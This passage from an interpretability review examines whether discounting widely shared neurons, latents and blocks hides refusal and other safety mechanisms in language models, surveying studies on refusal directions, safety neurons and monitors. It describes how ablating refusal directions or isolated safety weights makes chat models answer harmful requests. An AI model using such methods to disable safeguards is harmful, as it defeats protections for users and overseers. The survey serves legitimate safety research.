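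Averaging over many pairs still gives less weight to mechanisms that both sides share. Researchers often define a refusal direction as the average activation on one group of inputs minus the average on another, so anything constant across the two groups cancels out. To find attention heads that detect harm, Chu and colleagues take each head's attention to the changed word in the harmful prompt and subtract its attention to the corresponding word in the harmless one, so a head that attends equally to both words scores zero.

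For the heads and neurons that carry out the refusal, they instead measure how strongly each one pushes along the refusal direction during harmful responses only. This step doesn't discount units that push just as hard during harmless responses, so those units can still score highly. Strengthening all three groups raised the average share of safe responses under a jailbreak attack from 43.2% to 69.7% across six models and lowered accuracy on ordinary benchmarks by 1.7%. This supports the selection as a whole but doesn't show which of the two scoring rules is better.

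### What the standard tests can detect

Evaluating a circuit on the same pair of inputs used to find it will not reveal what cancelled out between them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the evaluation used in MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Each test input comes with a fixed second input. The evaluation replaces all activations outside the proposed circuit with their values on the second input, and the circuit scores well if the model's predictions barely change.

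In the bomb and poison pair, the refusal neuron has a value of 2.0 on both inputs. A circuit that omits this neuron scores no worse, because the evaluation replaces 2.0 with 2.0 and the refusal mechanism keeps working. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the second prompt "essentially defines the task". That study of multiple-choice questions therefore uses two kinds of second prompt, one that changes the letter of the right answer and one that changes its content.

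Using several contrasts is standard advice. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when exploring, to narrow down what each component does, and a wide range of prompts when confirming a circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation and testing the result on families of prompts that weren't used to find it. Ablation to zero would have revealed the refusal neuron in the bomb and poison pair, because changing its value from 2.0 to zero changes the output regardless of the other prompt.

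A poorly chosen comparison set can also make a mechanism look more specific than it is. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits across five small models, and the circuits looked different for common and rare tokens.

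The differences had little to do with how the models worked. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped on the others, and the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The tests did detect a real difference in other small models trained to follow two separate rules. A specificity weight across the frequency ranges would have given the most weight to connections that were largely accidents of the search, and the least to the shared connections that performed the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on every condition before concluding that the mechanisms differ. For a specificity weight, this would mean checking that a unit listed for only one kind of query has no effect on the others.

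### When nobody knows what to compare

All these remedies require someone to name the behaviour first. This is easy for refusal because collections of harmful requests already exist. If nobody has noticed a behaviour, the analyst can't sort queries by whether it occurs, so $p$ is unknown and only the overall count remains. A search engine has the same problem before a search, so it uses IDF instead.

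Suppose a model adjusts its answers to match what the user seems to want to hear, and does so on 60% of ordinary queries. In a collection of 10,000 queries, a neuron responsible for this would have an inverse weight of 0.51, and QRNCA's cut-off would exclude it. Anyone who suspected this behaviour could find the neuron by comparing queries that reveal the user's opinion with the same queries without it, but to anyone else it would look like any other common neuron.

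A few known cases may be enough to start with. Robertson explains that when a search system has some relevant documents, it can look for other terms that are common in them and add those to the query. Similarly, an analyst with a handful of incidents could find the units that recur in them, then look for other inputs on which those units matter. This would extend what people know about a behaviour, but it requires those first examples. It also wouldn't help with a mechanism that is active on every input, for which $p$ and $q$ are equal.

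When a mechanism is active on every input, the analyst can compare models instead of inputs. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) finds safety neurons by comparing activations in a model trained on example responses with those in the same model after further training on people's preferences. This method can detect a neuron that is active on every input if the further training changed its activation. The choice of prompts still matters, because the neurons found this way had their greatest effect on prompts related to safety. And a mechanism that the model acquired before the further training could be equally active in both versions, so comparing models would also miss it.

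## Are shared parts safety mechanisms or general infrastructure?

Units that every query depends on drop out of the ranking even when harmless queries are added. Whether this matters depends on what those units do, which the language experiments, including *Sharing Matters*, could not settle. Comparing unrelated tasks gives a better idea of what the shared units do.

### Six tasks and two sizes of unit

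Li and Subramani chose six tasks. The models had to add two-digit numbers, evaluate logical expressions, pick an object's colour from a multiple-choice list, and answer easy and hard multiple-choice science questions. The sixth, indirect object identification (IOI), is a standard test in interpretability. The model should complete a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with "Frodo".

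The researchers tested Qwen3 4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each task, they traced 1,000 examples and listed the highest-scoring 10% of units for each example. The task's circuit consists of the units on at least half of these lists. They built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and separately from single neurons, using both integrated gradients and RelP to score the units.

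They then measured two properties of each circuit. Reuse is the share of an average example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap compares the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the others. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ when task $B$'s circuit is ablated, the gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

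Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 55 points on average. The difference is only 5 points, so nearly all of the 60-point drop could come from parts that any task needs.

| Units and scoring method | Median reuse within a task | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
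| Heads and blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

A model uses much the same heads and blocks for every example of a task, but it also uses much the same ones for other tasks. At the neuron level, ablating a task's own circuit does far more damage than ablating another task's, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. The pattern held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of zero, but it was weaker in larger circuits. When they kept the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points.

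A specificity weight computed over these six tasks would therefore discount many of the heads and blocks and very few of the neurons.

### What the tasks have in common

Li and Subramani tested which parts of a circuit a task depends on. For each pair of tasks, they separated the heads and blocks in both circuits from those in only one. They used stricter circuits for this test, containing only the parts on the list for every example. They left out neurons because hardly any meet that standard for two tasks.

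Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the parts exclusive to one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. On addition, ablating the exclusive parts removed 95% of the model's accuracy, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

This result weighs against discounting shared heads and blocks. On five of the six tasks, the discount would remove the parts the model depends on most, and the remaining parts would not be specific to the task either. Li and Subramani suspect that the remaining parts are noise from the attribution method, or contribute to the task but cannot support it on their own.

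The shared core looks mostly like infrastructure. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks share 17 parts, and 14 of these are MLP blocks, half of the MLP blocks in the model. Li and Subramani did not study what these blocks do, but they suggest general work such as storing knowledge and converting tokens into a form that later layers can use.

They examined the three attention heads using 16 prompts from each task. One is an attention sink, meaning that it attends mostly to the start-of-text marker, and it gives only 10% of its attention to the body of the prompt. Another gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt and tends to pick out whatever the task is about, with 34% on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, where it favours the answer letters in the multiple-choice tasks. A head that picks out the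 important words might well help a model read a dangerous request, but it would also help the model read harmless text, such as a recipe.

The small number of MLP blocks also accounts for some of the overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, so each example's list has 24 places. With integrated gradients, MLP blocks fill between 20 and 24 of those places on average, depending on the task, and the model has only 26 of them. If they filled all 24 places, any two lists would share at least 22 blocks, even for unrelated tasks. In the Gemma models, the circuits for logical expressions and IOI were identical, which reflects the size of the units more than any similarity between logic and names.

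Li and Subramani mostly treat the overlap as a limitation of the method, because two tasks may use different features inside the same block, and a circuit made of whole blocks cannot separate those features. But they also suggest that models may really reuse the same computations for many purposes, which could help them generalise. In that case, the shared core is "a meaningful subject of study in and of itself".

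They end by asking whether attribution methods could "explicitly incorporate some notion of specificity". QRNCA's inverse weight is one way to do that. The weight makes sense if the overlap is a flaw in the method, but if the reuse is real, it would hide what researchers ought to study.

None of the six tasks requires a model to refuse, deceive, pursue a goal or write more than a short answer. A refusal mechanism would not be active on these tasks, so it could not have appeared in the shared core. The study is good evidence that ordinary tasks share infrastructure, but it did not test what harmful requests share.

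### Reuse of an algorithm

Older work on attention heads supports the second reading. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI with a task in which GPT-2 Medium reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. It found that the two circuits shared 25 of 32 important heads, or 78%.

The heads also seemed to do the same jobs in both tasks. Some heads detect a repeated word, and later heads copy a word from earlier in the text. The repeated name in IOI causes the copying heads to ignore that name and copy the other one, while the repeated object in the colour task directs them to the place to copy from.

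GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour task with one of the three colours on the list, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and his co-authors found that some heads that matter for IOI were also active on this task but gave the copying heads no useful signal. When they adjusted four heads to act more as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This result is much stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than the overlap alone.

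Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind do not separate a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. This criticism is fair for the 78% figure but less so for the intervention. The IOI heads are also not needed for every task. Merullo and colleagues note that in GPT-2 Small, the IOI circuit shares essentially no heads with a circuit for completing a date range with a later year. But they traced only attention heads, so their results don't cover the MLP blocks that make up most of the core in Llama 3.2 3B.

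Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, included the blocks. They studied five models with up to 8 billion parameters on ten main tasks, including matching verbs to subjects and recalling capital cities. Each circuit is the smallest set of connections between heads and blocks they could find that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance on the task.

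Every MLP block appeared in every circuit, but most of the connections between blocks were not common to all the tasks. The connections that were common to all of them ran mostly from one MLP block to another and spanned all the layers, so Hanna and colleagues call them an "MLP backbone". Two circuits typically shared only 11% of their combined connections. Leaving out the backbone cut each circuit to half its size or less, but lowered this figure only to 10%.

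Hanna and colleagues also found little overlap when they built circuits from whole heads and blocks, unlike Li and Subramani. One reason may be that their circuits vary in size, since a small circuit cannot score highly on this measure against a large one. The tasks also differ. The very high overlap in the Gemma models may not be typical of transformers.

Another of their tests measured how well one task's circuit could perform a different task. Circuits for grammar and word meaning did somewhat better on each other's tasks than on tasks such as tracking objects or recalling facts, although they had few connections in common. The pattern was clearer when the researchers scored individual numbers in the outputs of heads and blocks. Two circuits can therefore do related work with mostly different units. A specificity weight would not discount these units, but the resulting lists would make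 one kind of mechanism look like several unrelated ones.

### Latents that are active all the time

SAE latents are meant to be active on few inputs, but some are active on more than 10% of tokens. These "dense" latents are hard to interpret, and researchers have suspected that they are artefacts of training. If so, discounting them would not lose any information about the model's mechanisms.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training. They trained an SAE on activations from a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions that its dense latents represent from those activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If dense latents were a by-product of training, the new SAE should have developed its own, but it developed very few. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number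 of ordinary latents, the new SAE did develop dense latents.

So the density comes from the model's activations, but not every dense latent necessarily stands for something. Sun and colleagues think some may be noisy mixtures of rarer features. An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same overall set of directions but divide it into different latents. An analyst who discounts one dense latent may therefore be discounting an arbitrary part of a real structure in the model's activations.

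Most dense latents also come in pairs that point in opposite directions. The two latents in a pair represent opposite ends of one scale, and the workshop version found that they are never active together. A direction that the model uses on nearly every token could therefore appear as two latents, each active about half the time, and counting each latent's appearances would understate how common the direction is.

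Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes.

| Class | What the latents represent |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | Whichever idea is currently active in the text |
| Nullspace | Signals with little direct effect on the predicted word, some of which control how confident the prediction is |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
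| Meaningful-word | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most |

These are mostly functions that any text requires, which supports the view that widely shared units are infrastructure. None is a safety mechanism.

The context-binding latents are the least like general infrastructure. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers strengthened one latent in such a pair, the model's continuation often moved towards the idea that the latent had marked earlier in that text. A language model judge could nearly always match these continuations to a latent when it saw examples from the same text, but it was unsure in 53% to 80% of cases when the examples came from other texts. Anyone who expects a latent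 to have one fixed meaning would probably dismiss these latents as noise.

The study provides little evidence about refusal, because refusal is rare in ordinary text and a refusal latent would be active on far fewer than 10% of tokens, too few to count as dense. A mechanism that acted on all text, such as general goal tracking, would be dense if it existed and the SAE captured it. Sun and colleagues have explained less than half of the dense latents, so one of the others could be such a mechanism, although a base model with 2 billion parameters is unlikely to have one.

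### A discount before attribution begins

Some researchers train SAEs so that dense latents do not form. This works like a specificity weight, except that it takes effect before anyone chooses a query to explain.

*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a way to remove latents that are active on a large share of tokens. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero unless its value passes a threshold, and training normally penalises the average number of latents active per token. That average is the sum over all latents of $f_i$, the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active. The penalty is therefore the same whether one latent is active on half of all tokens or fifty latents are each active on 1%.

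The new penalty adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Leaving out the overall strength of the penalty, it has the form

$$\sum_i f_i + \frac{1}{f_0}\sum_i f_i^2,$$

where $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term begins to dominate. With $f_0$ at 0.1, a latent active on half of all tokens costs 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0. Fifty latents active on 1% each cost only 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 in total. Training therefore favours the fifty rare latents unless the single common one is much better at reproducing the activations.

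The comparison set here is the training text. The penalty on a refusal latent active on one token in a thousand would be only 1% higher than the ordinary penalty, while the penalty on a latent active on every token would be eleven times the ordinary one. The discount therefore has little effect on refusal as long as refusals are rare in the training text, and it most affects mechanisms that are always active.

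In tests on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the penalty removed most high-frequency latents and made the SAE slightly worse at reproducing activations. To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe each latent and then predict where it would be active. They weighted frequent latents more heavily in the average, because an uninterpretable latent does more harm if it is often active. On this measure, SAEs trained with the penalty tended to do better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs.

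A reader objected in the comments that frequent latents might be real features of the model. If so, splitting them into rarer ones could improve the interpretability scores while making the SAE less faithful to how the model works. One of the researchers replied that something like this was "pretty plausible" and that they had released the method as an idea, not because they were confident it was better. The results of Sun and colleagues strengthen the objection, and their paper cites this penalty as one of the efforts that its findings call into question.

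Google DeepMind has since used a related secondary penalty on high-frequency latents to train the SAEs it released for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues also found that rarer latents tend to be easier to interpret, which is a practical reason to prefer them.

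McDougall and colleagues suggest using the release to check whether models pursue hidden goals, but the penalty could interfere with that use. If a model had a goal-tracking signal that was always active, an SAE without frequent latents would have to split the signal among several rarer latents or fail to reproduce it. If the signal were split, each piece would look specific to some kind of text, so a specificity weight applied later would not discount it more than usual. McDougall and colleagues do not report what happened to the signals that dense latents would otherwise have carried, so it is unclear how often such splitting or loss occurs.

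### What the size of the unit decides

Whether a part counts as shared depends heavily on its size. Each MLP block in Llama 3.2 3B contains 8,192 neurons. If addition relies on 30 of them and science questions rely on 30 others, the two tasks share the block but no neurons.

With six tasks as the comparison set, QRNCA's formula gives a block on all six lists a weight of $\ln(6/7)$, or about −0.15, and a neuron on one list a weight of $\ln(6/2)$, or about 1.10. Applying the formula to blocks would downweight the 14 that all six tasks use, which hold about 115,000 neurons. This would hide any refusal neurons among them, even if no other task used those neurons. The formula would discount a refusal neuron only for appearing on many lists itself if it were applied to neurons instead.

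Some neurons appear on several lists. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit from integrated gradients has 916 neurons, and on average 51 of them are also in another task's circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about nine. A discount at this level would affect only these few shared neurons. They may resemble the always-on neurons that other researchers have removed from their circuits, but Li and Subramani did not ablate them separately, so nobody knows how much they matter.

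Moving from neurons to SAE latents changed the specificity gap much less than moving from blocks to neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the average gap was 28.3% of a task's original accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons, compared with −0.2% for heads and blocks. Latent circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 latents against 2,242 neurons.

Using small units still doesn't show what the shared ones do. On IOI, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 latents that were on the lists for at least half of the sentences, and the model still got every answer right. When they ablated each sentence's own top 10% instead, the correct name became at least 100,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between sentences. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each sentence's own list is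 several times longer than the shared list.

Addition gave the opposite result. Ablating the latents that recurred across sums removed all of the model's accuracy on addition, while ablating another task's latents removed less than a third. So a specificity weight computed over IOI sentences would discount the template and keep the latents that pick the name, but one computed over sums would discount latents the model needs to add.

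## Refusal: a shared core, and what filtering does to it

Li and Subramani's study of six tasks left open whether refusals on different subjects use the same parts of a model. Much of the research on refusal builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They computed a model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Removing this direction made chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones too.

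If one direction controls refusals about weapons, drugs and fraud, then refusal is a mechanism shared across topics, as the case against the discount assumes. But a specificity weight scores individual units, such as neurons or latents, and a direction usually combines contributions from many of them. If different units contribute on different topics, the weight would hardly discount refusal, even if their contributions always add up to the same direction.

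### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals made for different reasons, using eleven categories of prompt from four benchmarks. Six categories involve safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. Two involve things a model cannot do, such as transcribing audio, or questions that treat it as a person. Two contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last comes from a test of over-refusal, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe.

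They computed a separate refusal direction for each category in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for unrelated ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, but those for general harmful requests and for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain these differences. Subject matter doesn't explain them well either, since each category covered many subjects.

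Strengthening any of the eleven directions nevertheless made the models refuse. At the highest setting, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. The choice of direction mostly affected the reason Gemma gave. With the direction for questions that treat Gemma as a person, all the refusals in a sample cited its limits as an AI. With the direction for general harmful requests, all cited safety or ethics. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions work like a single control for whether the model refuses, but differ in how it refuses.

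The highest setting is a weak test of that conclusion because the model refuses nearly everything, which hides any differences between the directions. At about a third of that strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless requests, depending on the direction.

The evidence from removing directions is also weaker than it first appears. Removing one category's direction usually left most refusals in other categories intact. According to the main text, removing a direction built from all eleven categories eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. But the appendix lists those figures under other ways of building a direction, and gives averages of 35% to 46% for a mixture of all eleven. So the categories have something in common, but it is unclear how much of refusal depends on it.

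### The latents that refusals share

Joad and colleagues then looked for individual SAE latents by scoring each one with the $p - q$ rule, which compares how often a latent is active on refused harmful prompts and on answered harmless ones. They read the latents at the last token before the reply, so a latent that is active only on a dangerous word earlier in the prompt would be missing from their lists.

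GPT-4 labelled the top ten latents for the combined data and for separate categories, based on the prompts that activated each latent most strongly.

| Where the latent ranked highly | GPT-4's labels, shortened |
|---|---|
| Across all settings | Harmful content; illicit content; disinformation and defamation; instructions that violate policy; requests beyond the model's abilities; impossible knowledge; questions that treat the model as human |
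| Hate speech only | Harassment; targeted abuse; coercive messages |
| Crimes only | How to commit crimes; help with crimes |
| Treating the model as a person only | Personal professional advice; exact predictions (two latents) |
| Unsupported requests only | Visual art; unsupported media; translation between media; audio transcription; unsupported languages |

The labels are not very reliable. GPT-4 labelled one of the shared latents "Harmful content requests" for the combined data, but described it as being about unsupported media when it saw only requests that the model could not handle. It labelled another as being about malware for the crime prompts and about transcribing attachments for the unsupported requests. Perhaps these latents represent something common to all such prompts, such as the model being about to decline. An analyst who studied only one category would give them a specific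 name and not realise that they were shared.

With the eleven categories as the comparison set, QRNCA's formula gives a weight of $\ln(11/12)$, about −0.09, to a latent that appears for all of them and $\ln(11/2)$, about 1.70, to a latent that appears for only one. The weighted ranking would therefore favour latents for portrait drawing and stock tips over those that recur in every kind of refusal. It would help explain why the model gives one excuse rather than another, but would leave out most of what the refusals have in common.

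The size of this common core is uncertain. For each of eleven categories, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 highest-scoring of the 16,384 latents in a layer. They report that 893 latents in one of Gemma's middle layers were on all eleven lists. This cannot be right, because their own table shows that two of the lists share only 767 latents, so the core in that layer can contain at most 767.

Even 767 may overstate the size of the shared core. Few SAE latents are active at any one token, so fewer than 1,000 may be active more often on refused prompts than on answered ones. The rest of each list would then be latents that score zero, many of which may never be active. If the software always broke ties in the same order, it would add the same inactive latents to every list. Joad and colleagues do not report how many latents on each list had positive scores. The few latents they examined individually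 are better evidence of sharing than the size of the core.

### Shared latents have larger effects

In an earlier study, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared latents matter more to refusal than specific ones, using seven categories of harmful request. For each category, they started with latents close to the refusal direction and used attribution to select the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the first word of a refusal. The seven lists had seven latents in common in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B.

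Intervening on the shared latents changed refusal much more than intervening on a category's specific latents, even for requests in that category. In Llama, the category-specific latents had little effect on their own. The shared set was no larger than each category-specific set, which had 13 latents in Gemma and 10 in Llama, so the number of latents can't explain the difference.

The specific latents still had an indirect role. Suppressing them reduced the activity of the shared latents by about half in both models, while suppressing a much larger random set reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Yeo and colleagues infer that the specific latents represent particular kinds of harm and activate the shared ones, which then lead to refusal. Haiku's refusal of the bleach-and-ammonia request had a similar structure, with features for dangerous chemicals leading to features for harmful requests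 in general.

A specificity weight computed over these seven categories would rank the latents in nearly the reverse order of their effects. This is the most direct evidence that specificity weighting can hide part of a safety mechanism. But the selection procedure favoured shared latents, because the refusal direction is an average over many harmful requests. A latent that was important for only one kind of harm, and pointed in a different direction, would not have been a candidate. The researchers restricted the candidates because attribution over all latents often selected irrelevant ones.

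The shared latents were also useful for monitoring. Yeo and colleagues trained a classifier on plainly worded requests, then tested whether it could tell plainly worded harmful requests from disguised ones that the model had answered. Its accuracy was 86% for Gemma and 75% for Llama when it used only the shared latents, compared with 68% and 51% when it used all the activations in a layer. A monitor built from a list that discounts latents shared across categories would probably lose the ones that made this possible.

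Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that some latents are inactive during ordinary refusals and become active only when others are suppressed, so no weighting would put them on such a list.

### Subtracting what ordinary queries use

Comparing refusals with each other can't separate a refusal mechanism from parts that the model uses for everything. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced a simple way to make this separation among a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They ranked the weights by importance for refusing harmful requests, then by importance for following ordinary instructions. They then removed from the list of safety weights every weight that ranked near the top for ordinary instructions.

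Wei and colleagues' reason resembles the one behind Tripwire's filter. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is harmful, and write a suitable reply. Much of this is not specific to safety, but they wanted to find the weights that contribute only to safety.

About 3% of the weights remained after the subtraction in the chat versions of Llama 2. Disabling them raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from zero to over 90%, while its accuracy on six general tests changed little. The 90% may overstate the harm, because the test counted any request as not refused if the reply lacked a typical refusal phrase, and Yeo and colleagues found that such replies are not reliably harmful. Like the masking experiment by Shi and colleagues, this experiment is good evidence that subtraction can leave parts that matter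 for safety, but it did not test the parts removed.

### Ten collections of harmful requests

If these weights are the model's safety mechanism, a method should select the same ones when given other harmful requests. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* tested this for four published methods, each of which selects a "safety region", the parts of the model that seem most important for safety. It applied the methods to ten collections of harmful requests, one from the original work and nine sampled from a larger dataset. It measured overlap as the number of units in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one.

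The method of Wei and colleagues has two versions, SNIP and Wanda. SNIP scores a weight by its estimated effect on the model's prediction error, and Wanda scores it by its effect on its layer's output. SafeNeuron, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, selects neurons that matter on every harmful query. NLSR selects weights from a small set of adjustments added to the model during safety training. The table gives the overlap before and after the study subtracted the region that the same method found for ordinary instructions.

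| Method and model | Overlap before | Overlap after |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP, Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Wanda, Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| SafeNeuron, Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| SafeNeuron, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| SafeNeuron, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| NLSR, Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The results for SNIP and Wanda are ranges because the study varied the size of the regions. NLSR did much worse on a Mistral model, where the overlap was only 0.01 even before the subtraction.

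The fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a block of consecutive layers. With all ten collections, it found that the model begins to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in roughly the same middle layers. But the study could not reproduce the original results for where the block ends, and the end point varied between collections. In Llama 2 7B, the possible end points were layers 16, 20, 24 and 29.

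The study calls the overlaps before subtraction low to moderate, because a perfectly consistent method would score 1. That is a strict standard for ten regions, since a weight that is in nine of them counts as a disagreement. Ten random selections of 9% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model would share less than one weight on average, so an overlap of 0.62 is a lot of agreement. That agreement is not necessarily about safety, because Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its inputs. The weights are the same for every collection, so large ones tend to score highly on any text.

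How much the regions agree also depends on which collections the study compares. Nine of the ten came from the same dataset and had nearly identical subject matter. For SafeNeuron on Llama 3, adding the last of those nine lowered the overlap after subtraction by only 3.3%, while adding the collection from the original work as the final one lowered it by 23.7%. When each collection covered a single kind of harm, SNIP and Wanda found more similar regions for more similar subjects, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

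### Why subtraction lowers the overlap

The overlap fell sharply with every method in the table, which the study interprets as a sign that safety and general ability are entangled in the model's weights. An example with invented numbers, close to SafeNeuron's results on Llama 2, shows what this fall can prove. Suppose 100 neurons are in at least one of the ten safety regions, and 62 of them are in all ten. Suppose also that the region for ordinary instructions contains 55 of those 62 and three of the other 38.

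| | In all ten regions | In only some | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before subtraction | 62 | 38 | 62/100 = 0.62 |
| Subtracted | 55 | 3 | |
| After subtraction | 7 | 35 | 7/42 = 0.17 |

The overlap falls because the subtraction removes most of the neurons the ten regions had in common. The regions already differed on the same 35 neurons before the subtraction.

This can be made exact, because the study subtracts the same ordinary region from all ten safety regions. Let $J$ be the overlap before subtraction and $J'$ the overlap after it. If a share $s$ of the units in all ten regions survives, along with a share $r$ of the others, then

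$$\frac{J'}{1-J'} = \frac{s}{r}\cdot\frac{J}{1-J}.$$

The overlap falls whenever $s$ is smaller than $r$. It would have risen if the stable units had been less common in the ordinary region than the unstable ones. For SafeNeuron on Llama 2, $s/r$ is about 0.12, so a neuron in all ten regions was about an eighth as likely to survive as one in only some of them. For Wanda, with the top 1% of weights in both rankings, the overlap fell from 0.57 to 0.31, which makes $s/r$ about 0.34.

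The fall therefore shows that most of the stable part of the safety regions is also in the region for ordinary instructions, but not what that part does. The 55 neurons could be infrastructure the model needs for any text, or they could help it refuse and also do other work. The fall would be the same in either case. The study did not ablate the regions. It presents its results as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are and leaves the connection with safe behaviour to future work.

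In an experiment by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, deactivating the neurons that SafeNeuron selects broke refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat but barely affected its general accuracy. This suggests that a neuron can rank highly on ordinary queries without being necessary for them, so subtraction may remove neurons that matter more for refusal than for anything else. But the loss of refusals could also have come from the selected neurons outside the ordinary region, because nobody has ablated the neurons inside and outside that region separately.

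Subtracting the ordinary region and discounting units that recur across the ten collections are different operations. In the invented example, the subtraction removes 58 neurons because ordinary queries use them, while a specificity weight would discount the 62 that recur in all ten collections. Applying both would leave 35 neurons near the top, all selected only for some choices of harmful requests. Some may respond to particular kinds of harm, and others may be noise.

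The weights that Wei and colleagues isolated had a large effect on refusal, even though other harmful requests would have led to a partly different set. Both results make sense if refusal depends on many weights and disabling enough of them breaks it. In that case, a region can be important without being the only one that would break refusal when disabled.

This matters for attempts to protect safety by freezing a region of the model during further training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues achieved only partial protection. Wei and colleagues found that freezing the region they had identified helped only against small changes to the model. They suggest that further training can create new routes around the original mechanism. If so, freezing even a perfectly identified region would not be enough.

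### Experts that process every token

Some models have parts that are shared by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Many recent models of this type, including Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4, also have shared experts that process every token. If widely shared parts did only general-purpose processing, the shared experts should contain few safety-related neurons.

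*SEAL* counted safety neurons in four such models. Relative to their size, the shared experts had 0.63 times as many safety neurons as the routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, and 0.86 to 0.89 times as many in DeepSeekMoE, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.5. The lower density fits the idea that shared experts do more general work, but they clearly do some specialized work too.

As with MLP blocks, a discount applied to whole experts would hide the safety neurons inside them. *SEAL* compares the activity of individual neurons on harmful and benign prompts, so it can find a neuron that responds to harmful prompts even if the expert containing it responds to everything.

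*SEAL* also trained small additions to the shared experts on examples of safe and unsafe answers. The additions made up no more than 0.25% of each model's parameters, but they reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 60% and lowered general capability by at most 1.4%. Shared experts, which are always active, can thus support a good deal of safety behaviour after training aimed at them. Neuron counts are weaker evidence of how much the shared experts contributed to refusal before that training, since a neuron that is more active on harmful prompts may have little effect on whether the model refuses.

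## Deception and goal tracking: is there a shared mechanism to hide?

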